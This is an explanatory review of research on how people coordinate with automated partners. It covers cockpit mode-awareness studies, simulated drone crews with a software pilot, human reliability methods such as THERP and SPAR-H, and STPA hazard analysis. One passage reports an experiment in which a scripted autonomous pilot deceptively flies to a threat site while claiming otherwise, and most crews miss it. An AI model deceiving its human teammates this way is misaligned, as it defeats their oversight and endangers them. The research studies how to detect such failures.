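Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied pilots in a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, flying a whole trip rather than a single manoeuvre. The A320 was one of the most highly automated airliners of the time, and the researchers wanted to find out whether newer automation had changed the trouble pilots have keeping track of it.

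Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. But there now seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems acted more independently and were more closely linked to one another. A pilot who hasn't just entered a command may have no reason to check what the automation is doing.

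In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter deliberately triggered the wrong autopilot mode during an approach, which made the aircraft descend steeply below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high rate of descent until the aircraft had strayed significantly from the path.

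Even a sample as small as 12 pilots is enough to show that this failure wasn't rare. If only a quarter of all pilots would miss such a descent, the chance that 10 or more out of 12 would miss it is less than one in 25,000. The runway-change study, in which nearly all the pilots got into trouble, is convincing for the same reason.

These experiments show how often pilots catch a mismatch. They don't show how often mismatches arise in ordinary flying, because the experimenter planted the wrong mode. Such mismatches might be rare, but they may tend to happen at bad moments. Woods and Sarter point out that the more trouble a flight is in, the more its crew must monitor, work out and tell each other. Awkward automation therefore adds most to the crew's work when they are already busiest.

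Cockpit studies like these also don't show whether a human partner would have been better. A copilot can select the wrong mode too, and the captain might not notice. Researchers need to compare a machine partner with a human partner in the same job to tell whether the machine makes coordination worse.

### A crew with a software pilot

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, made that comparison with 30 crews of three. Each crew flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and passed on speed and height limits, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer set the camera and agreed on a speed and height with the pilot. Each member had information the others needed, and they could communicate only by typed messages.

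The pilot was a computer program in ten crews, an inexperienced recruit in another ten, and an experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter knew the job and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The navigators and photographers were always recruits. All 70 recruits were students, 60 of them men. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions in one seven-hour session.

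The program was built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still had difficulty with the many ways people phrase things, so the researchers gave its crewmates a template for messages to it.

| Average result | Software pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
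| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates between crew members | 15 | 19 | 26 |

The mixed crews' mission scores were no lower than those of the novice human crews, although the researchers had expected them to be. In their journal article on the experiment, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude that the mixed crews performed as well over whole missions but handled targets less efficiently.

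The finding that the mixed crews did as well as the novice human crews is imprecise because there were only ten crews of each kind. The published statistics suggest that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points in favour of the novice human crews to about 110 points in favour of the mixed ones. The mixed crews' scores also fell between the first mission and the last, while the experimenter's crews improved.

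The comparison also leaves out the mixed crews' worst missions. In four of their 50 missions, the software pilot stopped interacting with its crewmates, even when they wrote to it correctly and on time. The researchers attributed this to technical difficulties, treated the four scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for measuring how well people can work with such a program when it is running properly. But a real crew would have to cope with a pilot that stopped answering in 8 per cent of missions, and this would probably be its most dangerous fault.

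### How do researchers measure coordination?

For each target, the navigator had to send information about it, then the pilot and photographer had to negotiate speed and height, and then the photographer had to say whether the picture was good. Two experimenters watched each crew and rated whether the right people told each other the right things, clearly and in time. The two raters' agreement was only fair (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), so the teamwork ratings are rough.

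Cooke and colleagues also have a measure that needs no judgement. If I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback, the coordination score is

(F − I) / (F − N).

Suppose the navigator sends the target's details, the pilot and photographer settle the height 60 seconds later, and the photographer reports a good picture 30 seconds after that. The score is 90 divided by 30, or 3. If the pilot and photographer had settled the height before the navigator sent the details, the score would be below 1.

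A higher coordination score doesn't necessarily mean better coordination. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews who talked over an intercom with ten who typed messages. The typing crews had lower coordination scores, which the researchers interpreted as a different way of coordinating rather than a worse one. Their mission scores were also lower, but that difference could have been due to chance. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, and crews with shorter delays tended to perform better. At Überlingen, a 10.5-second delay would have taken up more than a quarter of the time between the advice to climb and the collision.

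Another approach is to count how often crew members volunteer information ("push" it) and how often they ask for it ("pull" it). Pushing suggests people can anticipate what their partners need. In the novice human crews, questions about each other's status fell from about 14 in the first mission to seven in the last, while in the mixed crews they stayed between five and six.

Cooke and colleagues describe the mixed crews as requesting information more than they volunteered it, and as failing to mature. That may be right, but even at the end these crews made fewer requests than the human crews, so it might be fairer to say they both requested and volunteered less information. They also had to repeat requests more often, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

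Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, instead looked at the timing of messages. They recorded whether each crew member sent anything in each minute of a mission, then calculated the percentage of the pattern that consisted of repeated sequences. Crews with the software pilot had rigid patterns, while novice human crews had erratic ones. The experimenter's crews were in between and performed best.

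There is little evidence that a crew should be neither too rigid nor too loose. The paper's three example crews scored 52 per cent (software pilot), 34 per cent (novice) and 47 per cent (experimenter), so the "rigid" crew was close to the ideal one. Part of the rigid crew's regularity came from minutes when nobody sent anything, which count as a repeating pattern whether the crew is working smoothly or has lost touch.

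In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) looks for signs that a message contained something relevant to the task, that another team member took it up, and that it changed what the team understood or did. Josten does not treat the frequency of communication alone as evidence of how a team thinks.

### What happened when something went wrong?

Cooke and colleagues tested how crews handled surprises by setting up "roadblocks", such as a new target appearing mid-mission. A crew passed if its members told each other what they needed to know and dealt with the change. The odds of passing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about four times as high for the experimenter's crews as for the novice crews.

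The mixed crews' odds of overcoming a roadblock were only about 60 per cent of the novices', calculated from the published comparisons. There were too few roadblocks to rule out chance. Each appeared only when a crew reached a certain point on the route, so slower crews met fewer. Still, the result is the opposite of the pattern in the mission scores, and how a crew handles surprises probably matters more for safety than how many photographs it takes on a routine mission.

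Demir and colleagues also report a later experiment that focused entirely on failures. Forty students formed 20 crews, each with a navigator and a photographer. An experimenter in another room secretly played a software pilot with a limited vocabulary. This "Wizard of Oz" design let the researchers decide exactly when the "software" would fail. Each crew flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart.

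The crews faced three kinds of trouble:

- In an automation failure, information disappeared from the pilot's or photographer's display, and the crew had to get it from someone else.
- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed, for example by flying on before the photographer had taken the picture.
- In a cyberattack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew the drone to a site known to be a threat while claiming otherwise.

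Crews did poorly against the cyberattack. With practice, they overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, probably in part because automation failures are easier to notice. A blank display is obvious, and crews can remedy it by asking a teammate. An autonomous pilot that has misinterpreted something can keep flying and sending messages much as usual, so its crewmates first have to realize that anything is wrong. If this explanation is right, practice with a machine partner may not make people better at noticing its mistakes, and might even make them less watchful.

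The attack is harder to interpret because it happened only once, in the tenth mission, which also had the most targets. Crews might have missed it because it was deceptive, or because they were busy and tired.

Demir and colleagues describe one crew that handled all the failures in that mission and one that didn't. The successful crew's members wrote to each other more during every failure. The other crew communicated well enough to get past the display problem, but its navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure, and its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed during the attack or didn't know it was happening.

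Failures can also affect how people treat their partner afterwards. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of simulated drone mission and found that low-performing crews trusted the supposed software less than other crews did. The low trust could have caused the poor performance, but it could equally have resulted from it.

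A different experiment gives better evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled which participants had a faulty partner. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. Either could carry a light box alone, but a heavy box needed both. They could carry a medium box together, or one could carry it alone at one-thirtieth of the usual speed. Everyone played twice, and the robot failed at its job in the second game for half the participants.

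Participants with the failing robot liked and trusted it less. They also became less trustworthy partners themselves, as measured by their ability, willingness to help and integrity. So a fault in one partner can worsen the other's behaviour. But someone who stops carrying heavy boxes with a robot that keeps failing may be making a sensible choice, and on a real loading ramp it could be the safer one.

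### Was it poor coordination or a poor pilot?

In the main drone experiment, the software pilot's own score was much lower than the novices'. The mixed crews may have struggled just because their pilot was bad, which would make their difficulties weak evidence about coordination.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the program averaged 889 points, well above the human novices. With human partners it averaged 608. The pilot's flying skills were the same, but it now depended on people who wrote in their own way and at their own pace. Demir and colleagues observe that the program had knowledge of its own task but little of its teammates' tasks, so it couldn't work out what they needed or when.

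This is probably the best evidence in the series that a capable machine can do badly because of how it works with its partners, but it isn't conclusive. The software partners may have made the job easier in other ways. The program's scores with people also varied greatly, which suggests that a few disastrous missions pulled the average down. The pilot's score also depends partly on the navigator, because it includes penalties for flying the wrong route and the navigator provides the route.

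Crews with the experimenter as pilot scored about 150 points more than the novice crews, even though their navigators and photographers were as inexperienced as everyone else's. Cooke and colleagues credit the experimenter's well-timed questions and updates. But the experimenter was also a better pilot than the novices, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from prompting the others and how much from better flying.

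In another experiment, Cooke and colleagues kept the pilot's skill roughly constant and changed only what the other crew members believed about the pilot. All 20 crews had an inexperienced human pilot, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in 10 crews that the pilot was a computer program. Average mission scores were almost identical, at about 256 for those crews and 259 for the rest.

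The belief may still have affected how people worked together. Crews who thought they had a software pilot made 696 suggestions to each other, while the other crews made 511, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Their navigators and photographers were also more eager to work with the same pilot again. According to Demir and colleagues, these crews planned less and handled targets less efficiently.

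It is unclear how many participants believed that the pilot was a machine. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent said yes. The question itself may have suggested the idea, as Cooke and colleagues suspect, but some participants had probably already realised that the pilot was human.

### Can teammates catch each other's problems?

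Having someone monitor a machine partner may not catch every failure. Neogi and colleagues report that in Amy Pritchett's drone delivery simulation, no monitoring arrangement detected a degraded battery perfectly.

The researchers varied how thorough the monitoring was, when it took place and what information each team member had, and they counted correct detections and false alarms. Accuracy depended heavily on timing and on who had which information. A check doesn't help if it comes before the battery has noticeably weakened, or if the person making it can't see the charge.

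Busy team members put off monitoring partly because a late delivery has immediate consequences, whereas usually nobody notices a skipped check while everything is going well. Neogi and colleagues say that airline procedures explicitly require crews to make such checks for this reason, and that drone teams may need similar procedures.

They add that the accuracy of monitoring depends partly on what counts as correct. For example, a battery that is weaker than it should be may still have enough charge for the next flight. An alarm would then be correct about the battery but unnecessary for the flight.

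Simulated workers don't get bored or look at their phones, so a team can evidently miss a fault just because of how it divides the work and the information.

Neogi and colleagues also describe an effort to improve monitoring by the machine. Researchers at Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies built a software copilot that learned from a pilot's responses when to alert the pilot to disagreements between position sensors during a landing. Its rules for giving alerts stabilized after about 35 of 50 trials. It raised fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different phases of a flight.

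The "pilot" in the training was a script that gave fixed responses, and the final settings depended partly on the starting values. A real pilot might dismiss an alert because it was wrong, or because it came at a busy moment. A program that treats both kinds of dismissal as requests for fewer alerts could learn to stay silent when the pilot needs a warning. An experiment would have to test for this separately from how well the program matches the pilot's preferences, because a program that matches them perfectly could still be unsafe.

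### Do people and AI do better together?

The drone experiments tested whether a mixed crew could match a human one. Much other research tests whether a person working with AI does better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and the combinations did relatively better in tasks that involved creating something.

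This is a useful check on the assumption that pairing a person with a machine must improve the result. But it is only indirect evidence about coordination breakdowns. In a typical decision task, the AI offers an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Rejecting good advice may just be poor judgement, and the two don't have to coordinate their actions from moment to moment as a drone crew does.

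Later reviews also report mixed results. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a review of healthcare studies which found that AI often improves clinicians' performance but that "strong complementarity" between clinicians and AI is rare. Another review they cite reported lower trust, weaker shared understanding and more coordination problems in teams with AI than in all-human teams. Their own review concludes that teams with AI work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate to it.

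That conclusion is plausible, but the review doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. Kargarnovin and colleagues did not grade the quality of the individual studies because the methods varied too much for a single scale. Researchers studied performance most often, followed by trust.

### How far can we rely on these experiments?

Counting publications overstates the amount of independent evidence, because at least four papers analyse the same 30 drone crews. A chance difference between two groups of ten crews would appear in all of them.

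Nearly all the drone crews were students who had first seen the task that day. Professionals would know the work better and have practised with their equipment, which might prevent many of the problems. But the students knew that nothing was at stake and that the experimenters were watching. Someone overseeing a reliable machine for the hundredth time may be much less attentive than they were.

Researchers' decisions about whom to exclude can matter too. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested people who worked with four simulated drones at different levels of autonomy. Of the 49 people who finished, the researchers excluded six because their trust or distrust in the drones was far from average. Excluding outliers is common, but these people may be the most important for safety, because someone who trusts a machine far too much, or refuses to rely on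 it at all, could be the one who has an accident.

When a person plays the machine, researchers can choose when it fails, but it fails only in ways they thought of. The person may also find it hard not to help a confused crewmate. Real software can fail in ways nobody planned, as the software pilot did when it stopped responding. The experiments in which a person played the autonomous pilot are therefore better evidence about how people react to a given failure than about which failures to expect.

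The software pilot is also out of date. It needed carefully worded messages, whereas a current language model can handle typing errors and unusual phrasing. Repeating the experiment with such a model would probably remove some of the mixed crews' problems. The failure to volunteer information might remain, because a model can write fluently without predicting that the photographer will soon need the drone's height. A fluent partner's mistakes could also be harder to spot.

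The drone experiments' biggest limitation for safety is that their mission score gave the most weight to the rate of good photographs. The score included penalties for time spent in warning and alarm states, but a crew could still improve its score by taking more pictures while setting off more alarms. A crew that slowed down to check something it didn't understand would lose points for efficiency, even if slowing down was the safe thing to do. Under this kind of scoring, a Waymo car that waited behind a school bus for an extra minute would be rated a worse teammate than one that guessed correctly and drove on.

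The cockpit experiments come closer to measuring danger than the drone experiments do, because an aircraft that descends too steeply on approach can hit the ground. They also used pilots instead of students. But they didn't compare machine partners with human ones, and that comparison is what makes the drone experiments informative. An experiment with both strengths would give trained crews either a human or a machine partner, and record how often the aircraft got into a dangerous state and how long the crew took to notice.

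## How does this differ from analysing a single operator?

Single-operator analysis is a family of human factors methods for studying one person's errors, workload or awareness. An analyst using one on the Tempe crash might ask how likely a lone driver is to miss a pedestrian after 73 uneventful trips round the same route. Someone looking for coordination problems would ask how the driver could have found out that the software was holding back the brakes.

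Both questions are worth asking, and the older methods are less narrow than some of their critics suggest. They also produce probabilities, which analysts of coordination can rarely provide.

### Estimating how often a person will err

Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that someone will fail at a task. Much of it comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers calculating accident risk needed error rates for people to go with the failure rates of pumps and valves. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), one of the oldest methods still in use, the analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a dial or turning a switch, and assigns each step an error probability.

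SPAR-H, a simpler method written for the US nuclear regulator, deals with larger pieces of work. The analyst starts from a base probability, which is 0.01 for working out what is going on (a diagnosis) and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies it by eight performance-shaping factors:

error probability = base probability × F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

The factors cover available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and how the organisation runs the work. A factor is 1 in ordinary conditions and larger in bad ones.

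Suppose Ben must work out from his remote control whether the cart's parking brake is on. This is a diagnosis, so the base probability is 0.01. He is under high stress (a factor of 2) and the display is poor (10), so the estimate is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2, or one in five. If he is also tired enough for the analyst to rate his fitness as degraded (5), the formula gives 1.0, which would mean that he always gets it wrong. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors. With B as the base probability and F as the product of the factors, it is

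error probability = B × F / (B × (F − 1) + 1)

For Ben this comes to 1 / 1.99, or about 0.5.

An employer can use such estimates to decide what to fix first. A clearer display would lower Ben's figure from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas a good night's sleep would lower it only to 0.2.

But this calculation covers only whether Ben reads the brake correctly. He could see that it is off and still not set it, because he expects the cart to do so. An analyst could treat that as a second error with its own probability, but would first have to realise it might happen.

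### Sorting errors and measuring awareness

Accident investigators often want to classify errors rather than predict them, and many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influences. In the Überlingen collision, an investigator could place the Tupolev instructor's decision to keep descending at the unsafe acts level, and the practice of leaving one air traffic controller to work alone at night at the supervision level.

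HFACS includes poor communication and coordination among the people involved as one of its preconditions. TCAS would more naturally go under another, the "technological environment", along with the cockpit's switches and displays. An investigator can record there that the equipment was confusing, but has no obvious place to record that it was issuing instructions to the crew.

Other methods measure a person's state during the work. The most common measure of workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they did. In Mica Endsley's widely used definition, situation awareness means noticing the relevant things around you, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. Researchers can measure it by freezing a flight simulation, blanking the screens and asking the pilot, for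 example, how high the aircraft is and where the other traffic is heading.

These measures usually describe one person at a time, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the partners agree. Two people can each know a lot about a flight and still have different ideas about who is flying it. Partners can also agree and be wrong, as when the Patriot crew and their computer both classified a British jet as a missile.

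### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

Investigators sometimes write that a crew crashed because they lost situation awareness. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised this kind of explanation for replacing one label with another instead of breaking the event down into things that someone could examine. The explanation is also very hard to refute, because an investigator can find lost awareness in almost any accident. A crew that flew into a mountain, for example, evidently didn't know it was there.

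Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust as scientific concepts. They pointed to many experiments in which researchers measured awareness separately from performance. Performance can be good while awareness is poor, for example when an autopilot flies perfectly but its pilot does not know what it is doing. They also argued that the concepts help with diagnosis, since an overloaded operator and a poorly informed one need different remedies.

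The defenders seem right about experiments, and the critics about many accident reports. Before anything goes wrong in a simulator, a researcher can ask the pilot what altitude limits apply, and the answer could show that the pilot knows them. After a crash, the investigator often infers a loss of awareness from the crash itself, then cites it as the cause.

Even a sound measurement explains little by itself. One could fairly say that the pilots in the runway-change study who never noticed that the altitude limits had been deleted had lost situation awareness, but a designer needs to know why the deletion was so easy to miss.

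### How much does a human monitor add?

Suppose a machine misses one dangerous event in 1,000, and the person monitoring it misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one event in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100).

The person's errors and the machine's may well not be independent. Fog can hide a pedestrian from both the camera and the person, and a person who trusts the machine may look less carefully. Reliability analysts call this dependence. Whaley and Kelly's *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (2012) treats events as dependent whenever one changes the probability of another. It quotes THERP's definition, which covers tasks performed by different people as well as by one person.

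Under high dependence, one of THERP's five levels, the probability of failing at a task after an earlier failure is (1 + N)/2, where N is the normal probability of failing at it. For the monitor, N is 0.01, so this probability is 1.01/2, or just over a half. Both partners then miss the event about once in 2,000 times, 50 times as often as under independence.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the monitor misses what the machine missed | Both miss |
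|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 1 in 6,600 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Applying these formulas to a person and a machine is only an illustration, because THERP's developers meant them for human tasks. The result also depends on whether we start with the person or the machine. If we start with the monitor's misses and apply the high-dependence formula to the machine, we calculate that both miss the same event one time in 200, which is impossible if the machine misses only one event in 1,000 overall.

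Still, the example shows why a better monitor may not help much. Suppose training halves the monitor's own error rate, to one in 200. Under high dependence, the partners still jointly miss about one event in 2,000. Reducing the dependence from high to low, without the training, would cut joint misses by a factor of more than eight. An employer who looked only at the monitor's error rate would probably pay for the training.

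Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook's values for the five levels have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt at estimating dependence from data on students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, on a scale where THERP's low, moderate and high levels are 5, 14 and 50 per cent. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed at both actions. They also listed only pairs with at least one such double failure, which probably makes dependence look stronger than it usually is. The students had no machine partner, so we don't know which level would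 suit a driver monitoring a car.

Whaley and Kelly are more helpful on what causes dependence between failures. When whole tasks fail, rather than single button presses, they trace the dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. Strong enough new information can correct the operator's misunderstanding, but bringing in a different crew may not be enough, because the new crew can share the same assumptions.

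They also warn against routinely assuming dependence. The analyst needs a compelling reason, such as missing or misleading feedback. Such a reason often exists when a person monitors a machine, because the person may have little information except the machine's own conclusion, as with the Patriot crew.

### Looking beyond one person

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that human reliability analysis has never really moved beyond "a single operator, a single error probability". *A Survey on Team Errors in Digital Control Rooms of Nuclear Power Plants* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this claim some support, finding that the field has concentrated on individual errors even though investigations show that team errors contribute significantly to events.

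Human reliability analysis has long dealt with teams as well as single operators. The 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, has sections on the dependence between two operators at the same panels and on the effect of several operators in an abnormal situation. The US nuclear regulator's newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, treats coordination between teams as one of the functions in which people can fail.

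Airlines also began training whole crews around 1980. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but didn't convince him that the problem was urgent. Crew resource management, the training airlines adopted after accidents like this one, teaches crews to share information, divide the work and challenge a captain who is making a mistake.

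Some reliability models simulate crews as well as single operators. Chang and Mosleh (2007), in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response to complex system accidents*, describe IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context), a model for predicting the probabilities of a nuclear control room crew's possible responses to an accident. Azarkhil (2013), in *Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems*, examines coordination, supervision and conflict between crew members.

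Xiao and colleagues propose using language models to simulate the crew. They gave three simulated operators the roles of real people at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, including their rank and how readily they deferred to a superior. The program then gave them the events of the accident in order. In the Three Mile Island simulation, the crew took 134.8 minutes to correct their mistaken diagnosis, compared with about 138 in reality.

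That match is less impressive than it looks. Another program watched the conversation and gave the simulated operators hidden guidance when they strayed from the historical pattern, for example by recovering implausibly early. The simulation covered only about 150 minutes and, even with this help, passed only 43.5 per cent of the researchers' checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6 per cent for Chernobyl. It would be more convincing if it predicted how real crews behave in a simulator exercise that the language model has never read about.

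### Reliability models for a person and a machine

In all of this work the team members are human. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) is trying to include the machine. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, a paper for the 2025 ESREL safety conference on driverless cars and the remote staff who help them, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) propose giving performance-shaping factors to both partners.

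Some factors translate fairly naturally from a person to a car. The paper pairs a person's fatigue with a car's worn sensors or shortage of computing power. Experience becomes "system maturity", which reflects how much data and testing the software has had. A person's tolerance for risk corresponds to the safety margin or level of confidence at which engineers have set the car to stop. The team also has its own factors, such as the quality of communication and how well the operator understands each partner's role.

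The analogy is weaker for individual variation. One remote worker may be tired while another is alert, but cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Correa-Jullian and colleagues don't expect individual differences within a fleet. An analyst who multiplied the cars' error probabilities as if each car were a separate person would badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

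*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's experiment on drivers taking over from an automated car. Each volunteer sat in a simulator while the car followed another vehicle at a safe distance. After two to four minutes, the researchers made the car follow too closely. In half of the runs, the driver then received a message to brake, and in the other half there was no warning. Traffic was either light or heavy, and everyone drove all four combinations of traffic and warning.

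UC Davis' research summary *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* gives the probability of a collision as 6 per cent with a warning and up to 52 per cent without one. The same people drove in both conditions, so the difference came from the warning. The increase is roughly as large as the factor of 10 that SPAR-H assigns to poor equipment design. This is good evidence that a reliability model can include at least one simple kind of coordination. However, a warning only communicates from car to driver, and these drivers had practised responding to it a few minutes earlier.

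Trust also changed quickly. The researchers kept 50 of their 72 cases, and in those the share of people who agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 per cent before the session to 28 per cent after it. If trust can change that much in an hour and a half, an analyst can't treat it as a fixed multiplier.

The complete model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Correa-Jullian's doctoral thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), develops it as a basis for calculating the risk of automated driving. According to UC Davis, the model captured the relationships in the data effectively. But the 2026 paper still lists building and validating the complete version as future work, and the ESREL paper says there is little data on remote operators for validating such models.

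### What each approach does better

The piano ramp can illustrate the main differences.

| | Single-operator analysis | Coordination analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One person doing a task | Two or more controllers and what passes between them |
| Question asked | How likely is Ben to misread the brake, and why? | Could the brake stay off even if Ben and the cart both do what they were told? |
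| Data needed | Error rates, and ratings of stress, fatigue, training and the display | Who can set the brake, who is supposed to, and what each knows at the time |
| Typical finding | A tired operator with a poor display is wrong about half the time. | Ben and the cart each leave the brake to the other. |
| Typical remedy | Rest, training or a clearer display | An explicit rule about who sets the brake, and a signal when it is off |

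The biggest advantage of single-operator methods is that they give numbers. Uber, for example, had to decide whether a second person in the car was worth the cost. It would have helped to estimate how often one person would miss an emergency and how often two people both would, provided the analyst allowed for dependence between them. Even a rough estimate can show which of two designs is safer, although a precise-looking figure can be based on a lot of guesswork.

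These methods also direct attention to ordinary human limits, which someone studying interactions could neglect. At Überlingen, for example, better coordination between TCAS and the ground would have left the air traffic controller just as overloaded.

Coordination methods are better than single-operator analysis at finding dangers that don't begin with anyone's error. They rarely produce probabilities, partly because software doesn't slip at random as a person does. Uber's software delayed hard braking every time the same conditions arose. To estimate the probability of the danger, an analyst would need to know how often those conditions arise while the driver is looking away, and there may be no data on that until the cars have driven a very long way.

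Companies also tend to collect data on the machine alone. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) notes this about automated lorries and proposes also measuring the interaction, such as alerts and transfers of control. These measurements would give coordination analysts some of the data they lack.

The two approaches can also work in sequence. Cosmin-Spanoche describes hazard analysis methods such as STPA as a starting point for models that calculate risk. *Operational safety hazard identification methodology for automated driving systems fleets*, by Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, also combines STPA with a step-by-step analysis of what people and machines do at the same time. It makes sense to look for interactions first, because nobody can estimate the probability of one they haven't thought of. In the Navy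 missile case, an analyst could have carefully calculated how often a pilot presses the wrong button without learning that the software might swap the dummy for a live missile.

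## How can analysts find coordination hazards before an accident?

Analysts can take a diagram of a planned system, list what each person and machine might do, identify the combinations that would be dangerous, and work out what could cause them. Several methods organise this work. They seem to reveal dangers that other analyses miss, though much of the evidence comes from the people who developed them.

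Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 landing in Moscow that shows the kind of hazard analysts hope to catch. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, a little later than usual. The switches that sense weight on the wheels didn't activate, so the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow an aircraft on the runway, wouldn't deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as they always do, and quickly raised engine power to stop sooner. The added power sped the aircraft up instead, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

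Using thrust reversers in the air is dangerous, so designers block it, and raising engine power is sensible once the reversers are out. An analyst who asked only which parts could break might never have considered these two design choices together.

### STPA's four steps

Most of the methods build on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook. Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, works out how each part could fail, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do separately.

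They give the example of a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots kept braking harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the software, but an engineer who studied only the pedals might have ordered stronger ones.

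Suppose a hospital plans to run a small self-driving shuttle between its buildings. An attendant rides along to help passengers and can also brake with a button or steer with a joystick.

The analysts start by deciding what they want to prevent. The loss here is an injury, so they look for states of the whole system that could lead to one, and might list two hazards:

- H1: The shuttle comes too close to a person or object.
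- H2: The shuttle slows or turns sharply enough to throw passengers off their feet.

Neither hazard includes a part or a cause. Leveson and Thomas warn that an entry such as "brake failure" would restrict the search too early, since a shuttle with perfect brakes can still hit someone. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that the shuttle must keep a safe distance from people.

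The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can act on what and what feedback each controller gets. The software and the attendant can both act on the shuttle. The software gets feedback from cameras and wheel sensors, while the attendant gets it by looking through the windows and at a small screen. The analysts also draw any signals that pass between the software and the attendant.

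In the third step, they take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example for the software's braking | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it. | The software doesn't brake when a person is in the way. | H1 |
| The controller provides it. | The software brakes hard for a plastic bag while passengers are standing. | H2 |
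| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The software starts braking when the person is already too close. | H1 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon. | The software releases the brake while the person is still crossing. | H1 |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might occur and ways a correct command, such as a command to brake on ice, could have no effect.

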